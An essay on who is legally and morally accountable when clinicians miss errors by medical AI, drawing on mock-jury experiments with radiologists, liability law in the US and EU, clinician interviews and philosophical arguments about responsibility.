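Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two lawsuits against radiologists. One lawsuit was over a missed brain bleed and the other over an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether jurors learned the AI's error rates.

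| Brain bleed case | Jurors siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |

Radiologists who missed something the AI also missed were held no more responsible than those who had worked without AI, but radiologists who overruled a correct AI warning were held far more responsible. Bernstein calls this added blame an "AI penalty".

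The jurors had some reason to fault the radiologist. A warning is a reason to look again, and ignoring one without a second look is arguably careless. But her decision may have been sensible even though it turned out to be wrong.

Suppose the software flags 200 brain scans for a bleed, but only 20 of them show one. A radiologist who dismisses 170 of the false alarms and one real bleed is right in 170 of her 171 disagreements with the software, and she spares 170 patients further tests. None of those patients will sue her, so a jury will hear only about the bleed she missed.

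Jurors also know how the case ended, which can make the harm seem easier to foresee than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* discusses this hindsight bias and quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once jurors can see an abnormality that someone has pointed out, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. Normally, someone points out the abnormality after the harm has happened. If an AI marked it beforehand, the patient's lawyer can show the jury that mark.

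A radiologist therefore has a reason to go along with the AI's warnings even when she thinks they are false. Ordering another scan is legally safer for her, but the patient has to go through it and someone has to pay for it. Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". This could make doctors afraid to overrule the software when necessary, even though patients want them to.

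Telling jurors the AI's error rates made them more favourable to the radiologist. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right until they learn otherwise. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the information cut the share of jurors siding with the patient from a half to a third. The result is slightly odd, because a radiologist who knows the software misses bleeds has more reason to look for them herself. Jurors may have taken the AI's error rate as a sign that such bleeds are hard to see.

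The order in which a radiologist works also matters to jurors. In a follow-up experiment that Penn State describes, 282 people judged a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care when she had read the scan only once, after the warning, compared with 53% when she had read it both before and after.

The second reading didn't help the patient in this story. It may still be good evidence that the radiologist took care, which is what jurors had to judge. But a hospital shouldn't assume a procedure that impresses jurors also catches more errors. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether two readings reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality, as it did with the man's pneumonia.

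*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes a Shenzhen hospital's own rules for allocating responsibility. A clinician is liable for harm if she overrides a correct AI recommendation or skips the required verification. When both she and the AI are wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review the case together and decide how to divide liability.

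Under these rules, the missed pneumonia would go to a shared review. If the software had found the pneumonia and the radiologist had overruled it, the radiologist would be liable. The rule as described has no exception for a radiologist who had good reasons to disagree, so a careful clinician might reasonably decide that overruling the AI isn't worth the risk.

### When AI advice protects the doctor

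The brain bleed was either there or not. Treatment decisions are often less clear, and people seem to judge them less harshly.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge the treatment of a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and her doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every case, the dose she received harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

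The results are easiest to follow if they are arranged by the dose Ella received.

| Participants | Dose Ella received | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US adults | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German adults | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
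| German physicians | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In every row, participants judged the same dose more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. The difference was statistically significant for both doses among US adults, for the standard dose among German adults, and for the nonstandard dose among German physicians. Following AI advice therefore gave the doctor some protection, and even a doctor who kept to standard care could be judged slightly less reasonable for going against it.

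The effects were modest, though. All the averages were above the midpoint of the scale, so participants generally thought a careful doctor could have made any of these decisions. The researchers had told them that the doctor's decision made Ella worse, so they only had to judge whether it was reasonable. Bernstein's jurors may have been harsher because missing a bleed the software has found looks more like a mistake than choosing between two doses does.

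The results from US adults match those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which gave the same scenarios to about 2,000 people. The German physicians' responses add something new, because German courts appoint medical experts whose opinions often decide the case. The physicians Tacconelli and colleagues recruited came from four university hospitals, so they may be more used to new technology than the average expert witness.

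Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021), in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, explain that how doctors expect jurors to judge them affects their use of AI before anyone is injured. Doctors who expect protection when they follow AI will rely on it more, even when its advice is counterintuitive. If they expect to be liable whenever they depart from standard practice, they will be slow to use AI and may reject unusual advice that is right.

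### What the law would ask about the pneumonia

To win a malpractice case in the United States or Germany, the man would have to prove that the radiologist owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused his injury. The duty would be easy to prove because reading his X-ray was her job.

It is harder for the patient to prove that the radiologist breached her duty of care. The law compares her with a competent physician in the same circumstances, who can also make mistakes. If experts looked at the X-ray and agreed that many good radiologists would have missed the pneumonia, the patient would probably lose. He would have a much better chance of winning if the radiologist had signed the report without opening the image.

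AI may gradually change what courts expect of a competent physician. If most radiologists come to read each X-ray before looking at the software's result, one who doesn't may look careless. Courts could also come to accept that a radiologist can spend less time on an X-ray that well-tested software has cleared.

The man would also have to prove that antibiotics three days earlier would have saved his kidneys. If he would have developed sepsis anyway, the radiologist isn't liable for the damage, however careless she was.

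A radiologist probably couldn't defend herself by saying that the software had misled her. According to Health Imaging, the Yale radiologist Mezrich points out that the law treats decision-support software as the radiologist's instrument rather than her colleague. The software therefore can't share liability for bad advice the way a colleague might.

The hospital could be liable in two ways. An employer generally has to pay for its employees' negligence, though the hospital's liability is less certain in the United States if the radiologist works for a separate practice. The hospital can also be negligent itself. If it had known for months that the software tended to miss pneumonia behind the heart and hadn't told its radiologists, the man might have a claim against it even though his own radiologist was careful.

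His third option is to sue the developer under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. One missed pneumonia doesn't prove a defect, since no software finds every case. He might have to show that a safer design was available, or that the software missed far more pneumonias than the developer had claimed. The developer probably has most of the data he would need.

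In the United States, the patient would face other obstacles to suing the developer. Courts have often been unsure whether software counts as a product. The developer could argue that it had a duty to warn only the radiologist about the software's limits, or that the radiologist's mistake, not its own, caused the harm. The Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) blocks many state-law claims over medical devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review, but most AI devices reach the market by an easier route that does not give their makers the same protection.

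The European Union is making such claims easier. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* describes two planned reforms, one to the rules on fault and one to the rules on defective products. The European Commission withdrew the fault proposal in 2025, but the proposal on defective products became the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date, so software a hospital already uses may remain under the old rules.

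The revised directive states explicitly that software, including AI, is a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The legal test therefore includes a normative expectation. The man wouldn't have to prove that he believed the software was safe, or even that he knew about it, because the court would ask what safety he was entitled to expect.

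The directive also lets courts order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the man to prove that the AI was defective or that the defect caused his injury, the court can presume whichever point he cannot prove, as long as he shows that it is likely. The radiologist's failure to catch the pneumonia does not reduce the developer's liability to him, though the developer can try to recover some of the money from her or the hospital afterwards.

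The directive doesn't cover the radiologist's own negligence. The patient would still have to prove that under national law, which in Europe generally requires harm, fault and a causal link between them.

### Why there are so few court decisions

No court seems to have published a judgement on a case in which a radiologist and AI missed the same thing. According to a legal analysis quoted on the blog Ethical Psychology, precedents on injuries from AI are rare because AI models are new and few personal injury claims lead to a written opinion. Most malpractice cases in the United States end in a private settlement, and those that reach court can take years.

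Lawsuits over older technologies also took years to appear. Berlin studied lawsuits in Cook County, Illinois, and found that the first one over ultrasound came more than 10 years after its introduction. The first over CT came after eight years, and the first over MRI after four. The shortage of judgements on AI is therefore weak evidence that doctors or developers are safe from lawsuits.

The little guidance that exists tends to favour developers. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 paper covering the UK and Ireland, reports that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for healthcare AI because clinicians make the final decision. This reasoning is much less convincing if the clinician had no realistic way to notice the error.

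The mock jurors are a useful but rough substitute for missing court cases. Real jurors hear from experts on both sides and have to agree on a verdict. An expert could explain, for example, how often radiologists rightly dismiss the software's warnings.

Some scholars would rather change the liability system than wait for court judgements. *Artificial intelligence and liability in medicine* (2021) lists several options, including a different standard of care, insurance, indemnification and special no-fault schemes. With indemnification, for example, a developer promises to cover the hospital's costs if its software causes harm. In a no-fault scheme, the man could be compensated for the damage to his kidneys without proving negligence, though he would still need someone to explain how it had happened.

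### What clinicians think they will have to answer for

Many clinicians expect to answer for AI errors themselves. Mansi, Kim and colleagues interviewed 19 US physicians about an imaginary AI tool that recommends drugs and doses (*It's still 100% on me*, 2026). One said that if the tool missed "something really important", the physician would be the one responsible for "killing a patient". Another said, "it's my license that's on the line, not the AI's".

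The physicians were less sure how a court would treat their use of the tool. They were used to pop-up warnings about dangerous drugs, where they click to confirm that they have reviewed the risks and accept responsibility for prescribing. They didn't know whether opening an AI recommendation would count the same way. If it did, a doctor who only wanted to see what the AI suggested would create evidence that she had known about its advice and ignored it.

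The clinicians had similar doubts about correcting the AI. One wanted to tell the tool when its advice was wrong for patients with certain conditions, but worried about what ticking the feedback box would mean if a patient later sued. Another would give the tool only information that was already in the medical notes.

This reluctance could harm other patients. Most of the physicians thought it urgent to get the tool's errors corrected, because a colleague might act on the same mistake. But if reporting an error seems legally risky, a doctor may correct it for her own patient and tell nobody. The hospital would then lose one of the best ways to find faults that its tests had missed.

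One physician also preferred not to tell patients about the AI, because telling them might "advertise [that] I'm no better than the computer I sit in front of". If the man's doctors felt the same way, he might never ask whether software contributed to his misdiagnosis.

Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, had already reported on 10 interviews, apparently with 10 of the same 19 physicians. The interviewers asked what mistakes the computer and physicians might make but deliberately avoided mentioning the law, so the physicians raised their legal worries themselves. They considered their own clinical judgement the best protection for their patients and themselves, but worried that they or their colleagues would default to the AI's decision in a busy hospital.

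These interviews are better evidence of doctors' fears than of the law. Mansi and Riedl cite research showing that physicians often misjudge their legal risk, and that policy changes have little effect on how they see it. A hospital or developer may well have to pay for part of the harm, so "100% on me" is probably too pessimistic. The fear still affects patients, because worried doctors order extra tests and refer more patients to specialists.

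Junior doctors were more divided when Coen, McCarthy and Anderson (2026) asked them, in *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, who is responsible when something goes wrong after the use of AI.

| Who is responsible | Junior doctors |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 38% |
| Clinician and hospital or health district | 24% |
| Clinician and developer | 21% |
| Hospital or health district and developer | 14% |
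| All three | 3% |
| Developer alone | 0% |

Among the doctors who answered, 86% gave the clinician at least part of the responsibility, but fewer than half of those thought the clinician should bear it alone. Only 30 of the 86 eligible doctors took part, and the question didn't distinguish blame from liability or a duty to check. A doctor who chose "clinician alone" may have meant only that checking is the clinician's job.

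Larger surveys don't agree with each other either. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for a bad outcome from AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. In *Medical students and house officers' perception, attitude and potential barriers*, 55.3% of 1,346 participants in Egypt said the company behind the AI would be liable. Three quarters of the participants were students, who had never had to sign a report. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* reviewed research on physicians' attitudes and found no consensus on liability. Only 3% of the studies it reviewed mentioned malpractice. German studies suggested that physicians expect AI to lower their legal risk, for example by improving their records.

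AI can also add to doctors' responsibilities. In *Implementation challenges of artificial intelligence (AI) in primary care*, a London family doctor described software that estimates a patient's risk of various cancers. The doctor had first thought it would take away some responsibility, but then realised that "we've still got a responsibility to act on what they've told me". After each warning, the doctor had to decide whether to order a blood test and a scan, and might have to defend not ordering them.

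Professional regulators mostly confirm that the clinician remains responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, advised in 2024 that physicians who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. Ahpra, the Australian regulator, tells practitioners that they remain responsible for safe care whatever technology they use.

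The American Medical Association, which represents doctors rather than licensing them, has put more emphasis on others' liability. Its policy is that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for their systems' failures and misdiagnoses. The association also wants organisations to be liable if they require doctors to use AI in a way that prevents the doctors from reducing the risk.

The regulators' statements are about a doctor's professional duties and don't decide who compensates the patient. A medical board could find that the man's radiologist had done nothing wrong while a court ordered the developer to compensate him for the damage to his kidneys. The board could also discipline her for signing an X-ray she had barely looked at, even if the man hadn't been harmed.

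## Whether patients' expectations justify holding clinicians accountable

Courts and licensing boards decide who answers for an AI error under the rules they have. Whether clinicians ought to answer for the errors they miss is a moral question, and an obvious argument that they should starts with what patients expect:

1. Patients expect clinicians to catch AI errors.
2. This expectation is legitimate.
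3. Clinicians can meet it.
4. Anyone on whom others legitimately rely, and who is able to act, is accountable for failing to.

Therefore, clinicians are accountable for the AI errors they don't catch.

Suppose a clinic gives a doctor 60 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages each day and 20 minutes to review them, which is 20 seconds each. A man asks whether he can take ibuprofen for his back. The AI drafts a reply that he can, with food. His record shows he takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and the two drugs together can cause dangerous bleeding. The doctor reads the draft, sees nothing odd and sends it. Four days later the patient is in hospital with a bleeding ulcer.

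According to the argument, the doctor has to explain this and bear the consequences. That seems partly right and partly unfair, and the unfairness has to come from one of the premises.

### Whether patients really expect it

Good evidence supports something close to premise 1. Patients at the Mayo Clinic said in their own words that clinicians have a duty to check the AI's work, and most Americans who are open to AI reading scans or writing notes want a human to review the result.

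But these people asked for a check, which isn't the same as expecting clinicians to catch every error. The argument also depends on patients relying on the check they expect, and patients who doubt that anyone will protect them don't seem to be relying on one.

Reliance doesn't require confidence, though. An air passenger who thinks the airline cuts corners still relies on its mechanics once she boards. The man with the sore back may suspect that his doctor rushes through her messages, but he has to do something about his back, and he asked her because she knows more about medicines than he does. So a weaker version of premise 1 still holds. Patients demand that clinicians check AI's work carefully, and they rely on that check whenever they act on the result.

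### From attitudes to duties

Even if every patient demanded that doctors check the AI's work, that demand alone wouldn't oblige doctors to do it. If 90% of patients with colds expected antibiotics, doctors would still be right to refuse, because antibiotics don't work against viruses.

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that writers move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. The same worry persists in empirical bioethics, which uses interviews and surveys to help work out what is right in medicine. *Is Hume's Law a valid argument against empirical bioethics?* argues that there are reasons to reject this objection to the field, and attributes its influence partly to how 20th-century philosophers read Hume. Others accept the difficulty and look for ways to reason from facts to moral conclusions. *Using symbiotic empirical ethics to explore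 the significance of relationships* cites a review that found 33 different methods for doing this in 33 publications, so researchers are far from agreeing on one.

*Acceptable objectives of empirical research in bioethics* points out that researchers who say their data only "inform" a recommendation still have to explain how. *Empirical research in medical ethics* finds that many published studies don't, and warns of "cryptonormativity", in which what looks like a report of facts contains an implicit value judgement. For example, a paper might find that patients want human oversight and then recommend it without giving a reason.

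The gap is easy to close if someone states the missing premise. One version goes like this:

- A clinic should not let patients act on a check that it knows nobody is making.
- Patients do act on that check.
- So the clinic should make the check, or tell patients that it isn't doing so.

A survey can support the second line but not the first, which needs a moral defence. That defence is fairly easy to give, because few people would defend letting patients come to harm through a false belief that the clinic could correct. A similar argument that doctors should prescribe antibiotics because patients expect them would need the false premise that doctors should give patients whatever they expect.

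The reasons behind patients' attitudes can also matter. Some patients want a doctor to check because software may lack information about their other illnesses. Anyone can test whether a particular tool lacks this information, and its absence is the whole problem in the ibuprofen case.

Many patients don't know when their clinic uses AI, and some probably picture a much more thorough check than anyone makes. A critic could say that their expectation is therefore not legitimate, but a doctor's duty doesn't come from her patients' opinions. An unconscious patient has no view about AI, and his doctor still has to make sure that the dose is right. According to *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, patients entrust physicians to act in their best interests, and physicians are accountable for their welfare. A doctor who sends a reply in her own name is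 giving medical advice, even if someone else or an AI wrote it.

She owes the man care because of her role, but the role doesn't determine how closely she has to check. A promise can be more specific. If the clinic's website says that a doctor checks every reply against the patient's record, he has less reason to ask a pharmacist about the ibuprofen. T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that people who have led someone to expect something, and have good reason to think he will lose significantly by relying on it, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning may be enough. The clinic can't use the man's ignorance as a defence if its own website caused it.

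However, the clinic wrote the website, and the doctor may never have read it. A duty that comes from encouraging a patient's reliance falls on whoever encouraged it. The doctor has that duty only if she encouraged his reliance too, for example by allowing a statement that she had checked his record to appear above her name.

### What clinicians can do

Philosophers often say that "ought implies can", a principle usually credited to Immanuel Kant. It means that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If premise 3 means that clinicians can catch every AI error, it is plainly false, since some errors have no visible signs and experienced doctors miss many of the others. The most defensible version is that clinicians can catch a good share of errors when they have independent evidence and time to use it. The doctor in the warfarin case, for example, had such evidence one click away.

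The management researchers Shefali Patil and Christopher Myers and the surgeon Yemeng Lu-Myers disputed the premise in a March 2025 opinion article in *JAMA Health Forum*. According to a summary in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), they argue that hospitals are adopting AI faster than lawmakers can regulate it. They say hospitals expect doctors both to use AI to avoid mistakes and to know when to overrule it, though doctors often can't tell good advice from bad. Myers calls the burden "immense, almost superhuman".

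The Viewpoint argues convincingly against a duty to be right every time. In McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025), Patil complains that doctors have to interpret AI "flawlessly", which nobody can do. But a duty to take reasonable care doesn't require that. The researchers propose remedies such as checklists, simulation training and records of which AI advice turned out well, so they assume that doctors can get better at judging AI if their employers help. Their warning that the burden will cause burnout and more errors is plausible, but it is still a prediction.

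The Society of General Internal Medicine, a US physicians' association, goes further in *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations*. It objects to the assumption that physicians will simply supervise generative AI and find its mistakes. It wants developers to build tools that physicians don't need to question, much as a pilot planning a flight doesn't question the GPS. Such tools would be welcome, but GPS receivers certified for aviation can warn the pilot when the signal is unreliable. A radiologist in Liège complained that AI never indicates when its answer is uncertain. Until it reliably does, someone has to question its answers, and patients have asked for that person to be a clinician.

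As the break-even calculation showed, checking can also do harm. An essay described in the trade magazine Medical Economics cites a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. When AI alone did better than people, adding a person made the results significantly worse. It would be odd to give doctors a duty that harms patients. But these results are averages, and the effect depends on what the person does. A doctor who only looks for facts the software lacked, such as a drug missing from its data, is less likely to add errors than one who second-guesses every answer.

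Lack of time is a harder problem for the premise. Opening a patient's record, reading the list of medicines and thinking about the answer might take three minutes, so doing this for all 60 of the doctor's messages would take three hours. A manager looking back at the ibuprofen message can truthfully tell her that she could have checked it. He could say the same about any of the others, even though she couldn't have checked them all. "Ought implies can" has to apply to her whole workload, or she would have duties that no one could fulfil together.

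Malpractice law measures reasonable care by what a competent clinician would do in the same circumstances. At about 240 words a minute, the doctor has just enough time in 20 seconds to read a 30-word question and a 50-word reply. If the time limit counts as one of her circumstances, she can be expected only to read the draft, and the clinic can lower the standard of care further by cutting the limit to 10 seconds. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, says automation bias is a particular risk under time pressure, so a shorter limit could also make her more inclined to accept what she reads.

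Someone can still be accountable when a doctor doesn't have time to check every record. Reasonable care can include knowing what one hasn't checked. The doctor can't open 60 records in 20 minutes, but she may be able to hold back the reply about ibuprofen or tell the clinic that the job can't be done safely. Her lack of time excuses her only if she had no such option. People can also be accountable for making a duty impossible. A surgeon who arrives drunk can't operate safely, but that doesn't excuse him. A clinic that allows 20 seconds per message is in a similar position when it says that no doctor could have noticed the warfarin.

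### Whether the nearest person should answer

Premise 4 is plausible in simple cases. Parents let their children swim further out because a lifeguard is on duty. If she sees a child in trouble, could reach him and doesn't try, she is accountable. But she controls what she does, and nobody has told her to watch more swimmers than she can.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a human operator who had limited control over it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

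One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were sending cooling water to the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which was misleading because that tank stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose repair set off the accident.

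In her other main case, Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors in 2009 and the autopilot disconnected, so pilots who were used to monitoring it had to fly the plane themselves. They pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice over and had begun replacing them on other planes, but had not yet replaced them on that one.

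Elish also describes a case in which the manufacturer was blamed rather than the technician. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating that it had delivered nothing. She suggests that the manufacturer was blamed partly because the technician had no way of knowing about the fault, and partly because investigators had spent months investigating it before the accidents became public.

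The doctor who sent the ibuprofen message is most like the Air France pilots, who, according to Elish, had enough information but were badly placed to act on it. Approving a draft also resembles Tesla's 2015 proposal, which Elish cites, that drivers approve each automatic lane change by touching the turn signal, a gesture that takes a second and makes the lane change the driver's decision.

Elish's cases show that this can happen, but not how often it happens in medicine. The Viewpoint cites research in which people consistently saw physicians as the most liable party, but patients in at least one survey put the hospital first. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't be, but she objects that "human error" usually refers to the operator and seldom to the designer or manager.

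Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, raise a related concern that, under the law in England, clinicians will take on the liability for AI, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat out of a machine. A doctor who can only accept or replace an AI's recommendation, such as starting insulin, becomes a "sense-check" on the system. She may not know that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds.

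The paper declares as an interest that Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, is himself "a potential liability sink". Clinicians have an obvious stake in this argument, as does Medical Protection, which defends doctors and wants the law changed. It warns, in a passage quoted by Mondaq, that clinicians could be in trouble whether they reject good AI advice or follow bad advice. This stake doesn't make the warning wrong, and the experiments with mock jurors support part of it.

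Clinicians may not be very free to refuse AI, which weakens regulators' occasional reply that they accept responsibility when they choose to use it. A radiologist in Liège told Koshmanova and colleagues that the group could say it didn't need AI, but that those who don't use it may feel they are missing out. Another thought companies were trying to make doctors dependent on their products. A doctor has chosen very little if the clinic switches on AI-drafted replies for everyone.

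In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias raises a different problem, which is that it may not be fair to hold anyone responsible. He argues that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and having alternatives to choose from. Someone who uses an ordinary machine as the manual describes is in control of it, and if it doesn't work as described, the manufacturer is responsible. When a machine keeps learning in use, neither the user nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

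One of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, for use in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers make it err towards false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse. Matthias thinks a healthy patient who is told she has cancer can't fairly blame the programmer, who made the sensible choice. In a footnote he rejects the remedy that patients ask for, an expert who verifies each diagnosis, because nobody would need the machines if there were an expert for each one.

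This argument doesn't fit most hospitals well. The Swedish screening trial found that AI can save radiologists a lot of reading even when they still look at every mammogram. Most medical AI also doesn't keep learning from each patient, so developers can test the version they sell. Matthias dismisses error rates because they don't rule out a mistake in a particular case. But a hospital that buys software knowing that it misses 5% of tumours has chosen to accept those misses, and it can be held responsible for that choice even if it couldn't predict which patients would be affected.

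Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise a machine's dangers properly. Much of his responsibility gap closes once designers, sellers and buyers answer for the decisions they controlled. The gap then covers only errors that nobody could reasonably have prevented, and he notes that societies already share the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

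These arguments show that "able to act" is a matter of degree, and that a person with a small share of the control should bear a small share of the consequences. None of them refutes premise 4, which is compatible with others being accountable alongside the person relied on.

### The case for one answerable person

Dividing accountability harms patients because it can leave them without an explanation. When the man with the ulcer asks what happened, the clinic may truthfully say that a doctor approved the reply, the doctor that she had 20 seconds to review it, and the developer that its software only writes drafts.

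The Liège patient who wanted a physician behind the AI therefore had a good reason to demand one. He can ask a named doctor about an error, and she can explain it in the context of his illness, which a software company can't do. A doctor who knows she will have to explain a reply also has more reason to read it.

The patients' case is more for having someone explain the error than for making that person bear the consequences. A doctor can telephone the man, explain why the reply was wrong and make sure his treatment is now right, whether or not she was at fault. Whether she should also be disciplined depends on what she could have done. Elish and Lawton both object mainly to consequences that don't match a person's control, so their objections don't rule out having one person explain.

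The doctor can say what she read and when, but she can't explain why the AI's draft didn't account for the patient's warfarin unless the clinic and the developer have to tell her.

Explaining an error can also hurt the person who does it. Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians often feel responsible for harm even when the organisation was at fault, and that some develop depression or post-traumatic stress. Learning from the mistake usually helps them, but there may be little to learn from an error that nobody understands. Patients asked for someone identifiable, but that needn't be the person who pressed "send". It would often be better to name a senior doctor with the power to change the 20-second limit.

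### Dividing accountability for a 20-second check

The argument supports dividing accountability, but not holding clinicians accountable for every AI error they miss. Clinicians are accountable for checking carefully, clinics and hospitals for making careful checks possible, and developers for defects and for disclosing how often their software is wrong. All of them are accountable for telling patients what the check can and can't do. Who is mainly accountable for the ibuprofen reply depends on how the error got through.

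| What happened | Who mainly answers |
|---|---|
| The draft recommended ten times the normal dose, and the doctor sent it | The doctor |
| The doctor had no time to open the record and no way to hold the message | The clinic |
| She could have held the message for a fuller check but sent it | The doctor and the clinic |
| A fault in the software removed warfarin from the list of medicines it showed her | The developer |
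| The developer had warned that drafts ignore other medicines, and the clinic didn't tell its doctors | The clinic |

The doctor can notice an absurd dose in twenty seconds, so she has no excuse for missing one. In the third case, she knew that advice about painkillers depends on what else the patient takes, and she knew that she hadn't looked. She bears less responsibility if the clinic penalises doctors who hold messages, and more if she has sent thousands of unchecked replies over a year without telling anyone that the limit was unsafe.

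Rather than give every message three minutes, the clinic could give three minutes to those about medicines or symptoms and 20 seconds to the rest. If 10 of the 60 messages are about medicines or symptoms, this would take about 47 minutes a day instead of 20. Someone has to sort the messages, and a question about a parking permit may also mention chest pain. But a clinic that can't spare the extra 27 minutes should probably not use the software for medical questions. Johns Hopkins Medicine reports that the Viewpoint also recommends that organisations track clinical outcomes and tell doctors where AI advice has worked and where it hasn't. A doctor who knew that drafts were weak on drug combinations could focus on checking those.

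Developers shouldn't be able to meet their duty by disclosing a single error rate. Knowing that 1% of drafts contain a serious mistake is little help if the rate is 8% for questions about medicines. Developers can also use disclosure to pass the problem on to doctors. Elish describes how regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly. A developer that calls its drafts safe because a doctor reviews them is relying on human backup in a similar way. It should have to test the software together with doctors working at the speed that clinics allow.

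Lawton and colleagues discuss an insurance scheme in which clinicians and software companies would pool the risk of paying for harm caused by AI errors, with premiums based on the expected harm. This would encourage safer practice only if premiums were higher for software that makes more errors and for clinics that give clinicians less time to check its output.

Lawton's team also suggests changing what the software produces. It could show the likely effects of each treatment, or the most relevant facts, and leave the recommendation to the doctor and patient. For the man's message, it might show "takes warfarin" beside his question instead of drafting an answer. The doctor could read that in two seconds and would know what to write, though writing a reply would take longer than sending a draft. The team thinks clinicians could more comfortably accept liability for decisions they understand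 and control. They haven't tested the idea, and software that overlooked the warfarin when drafting might also fail to display it.

Clinics could easily tell patients the limits of the doctor's check. The reply could have told the man that a doctor had read it but hadn't opened his record, and that he should ask a pharmacist before combining medicines. This would have given him a chance to protect himself. But a clinic could also use such a notice to blame him for his ulcer, by arguing that it had told him to ask. A patient who reads poorly or can't get to a pharmacy can't do much with a warning. The notice is fair only if the patient can also reply to ask for a doctor to look at his record, and one then does.
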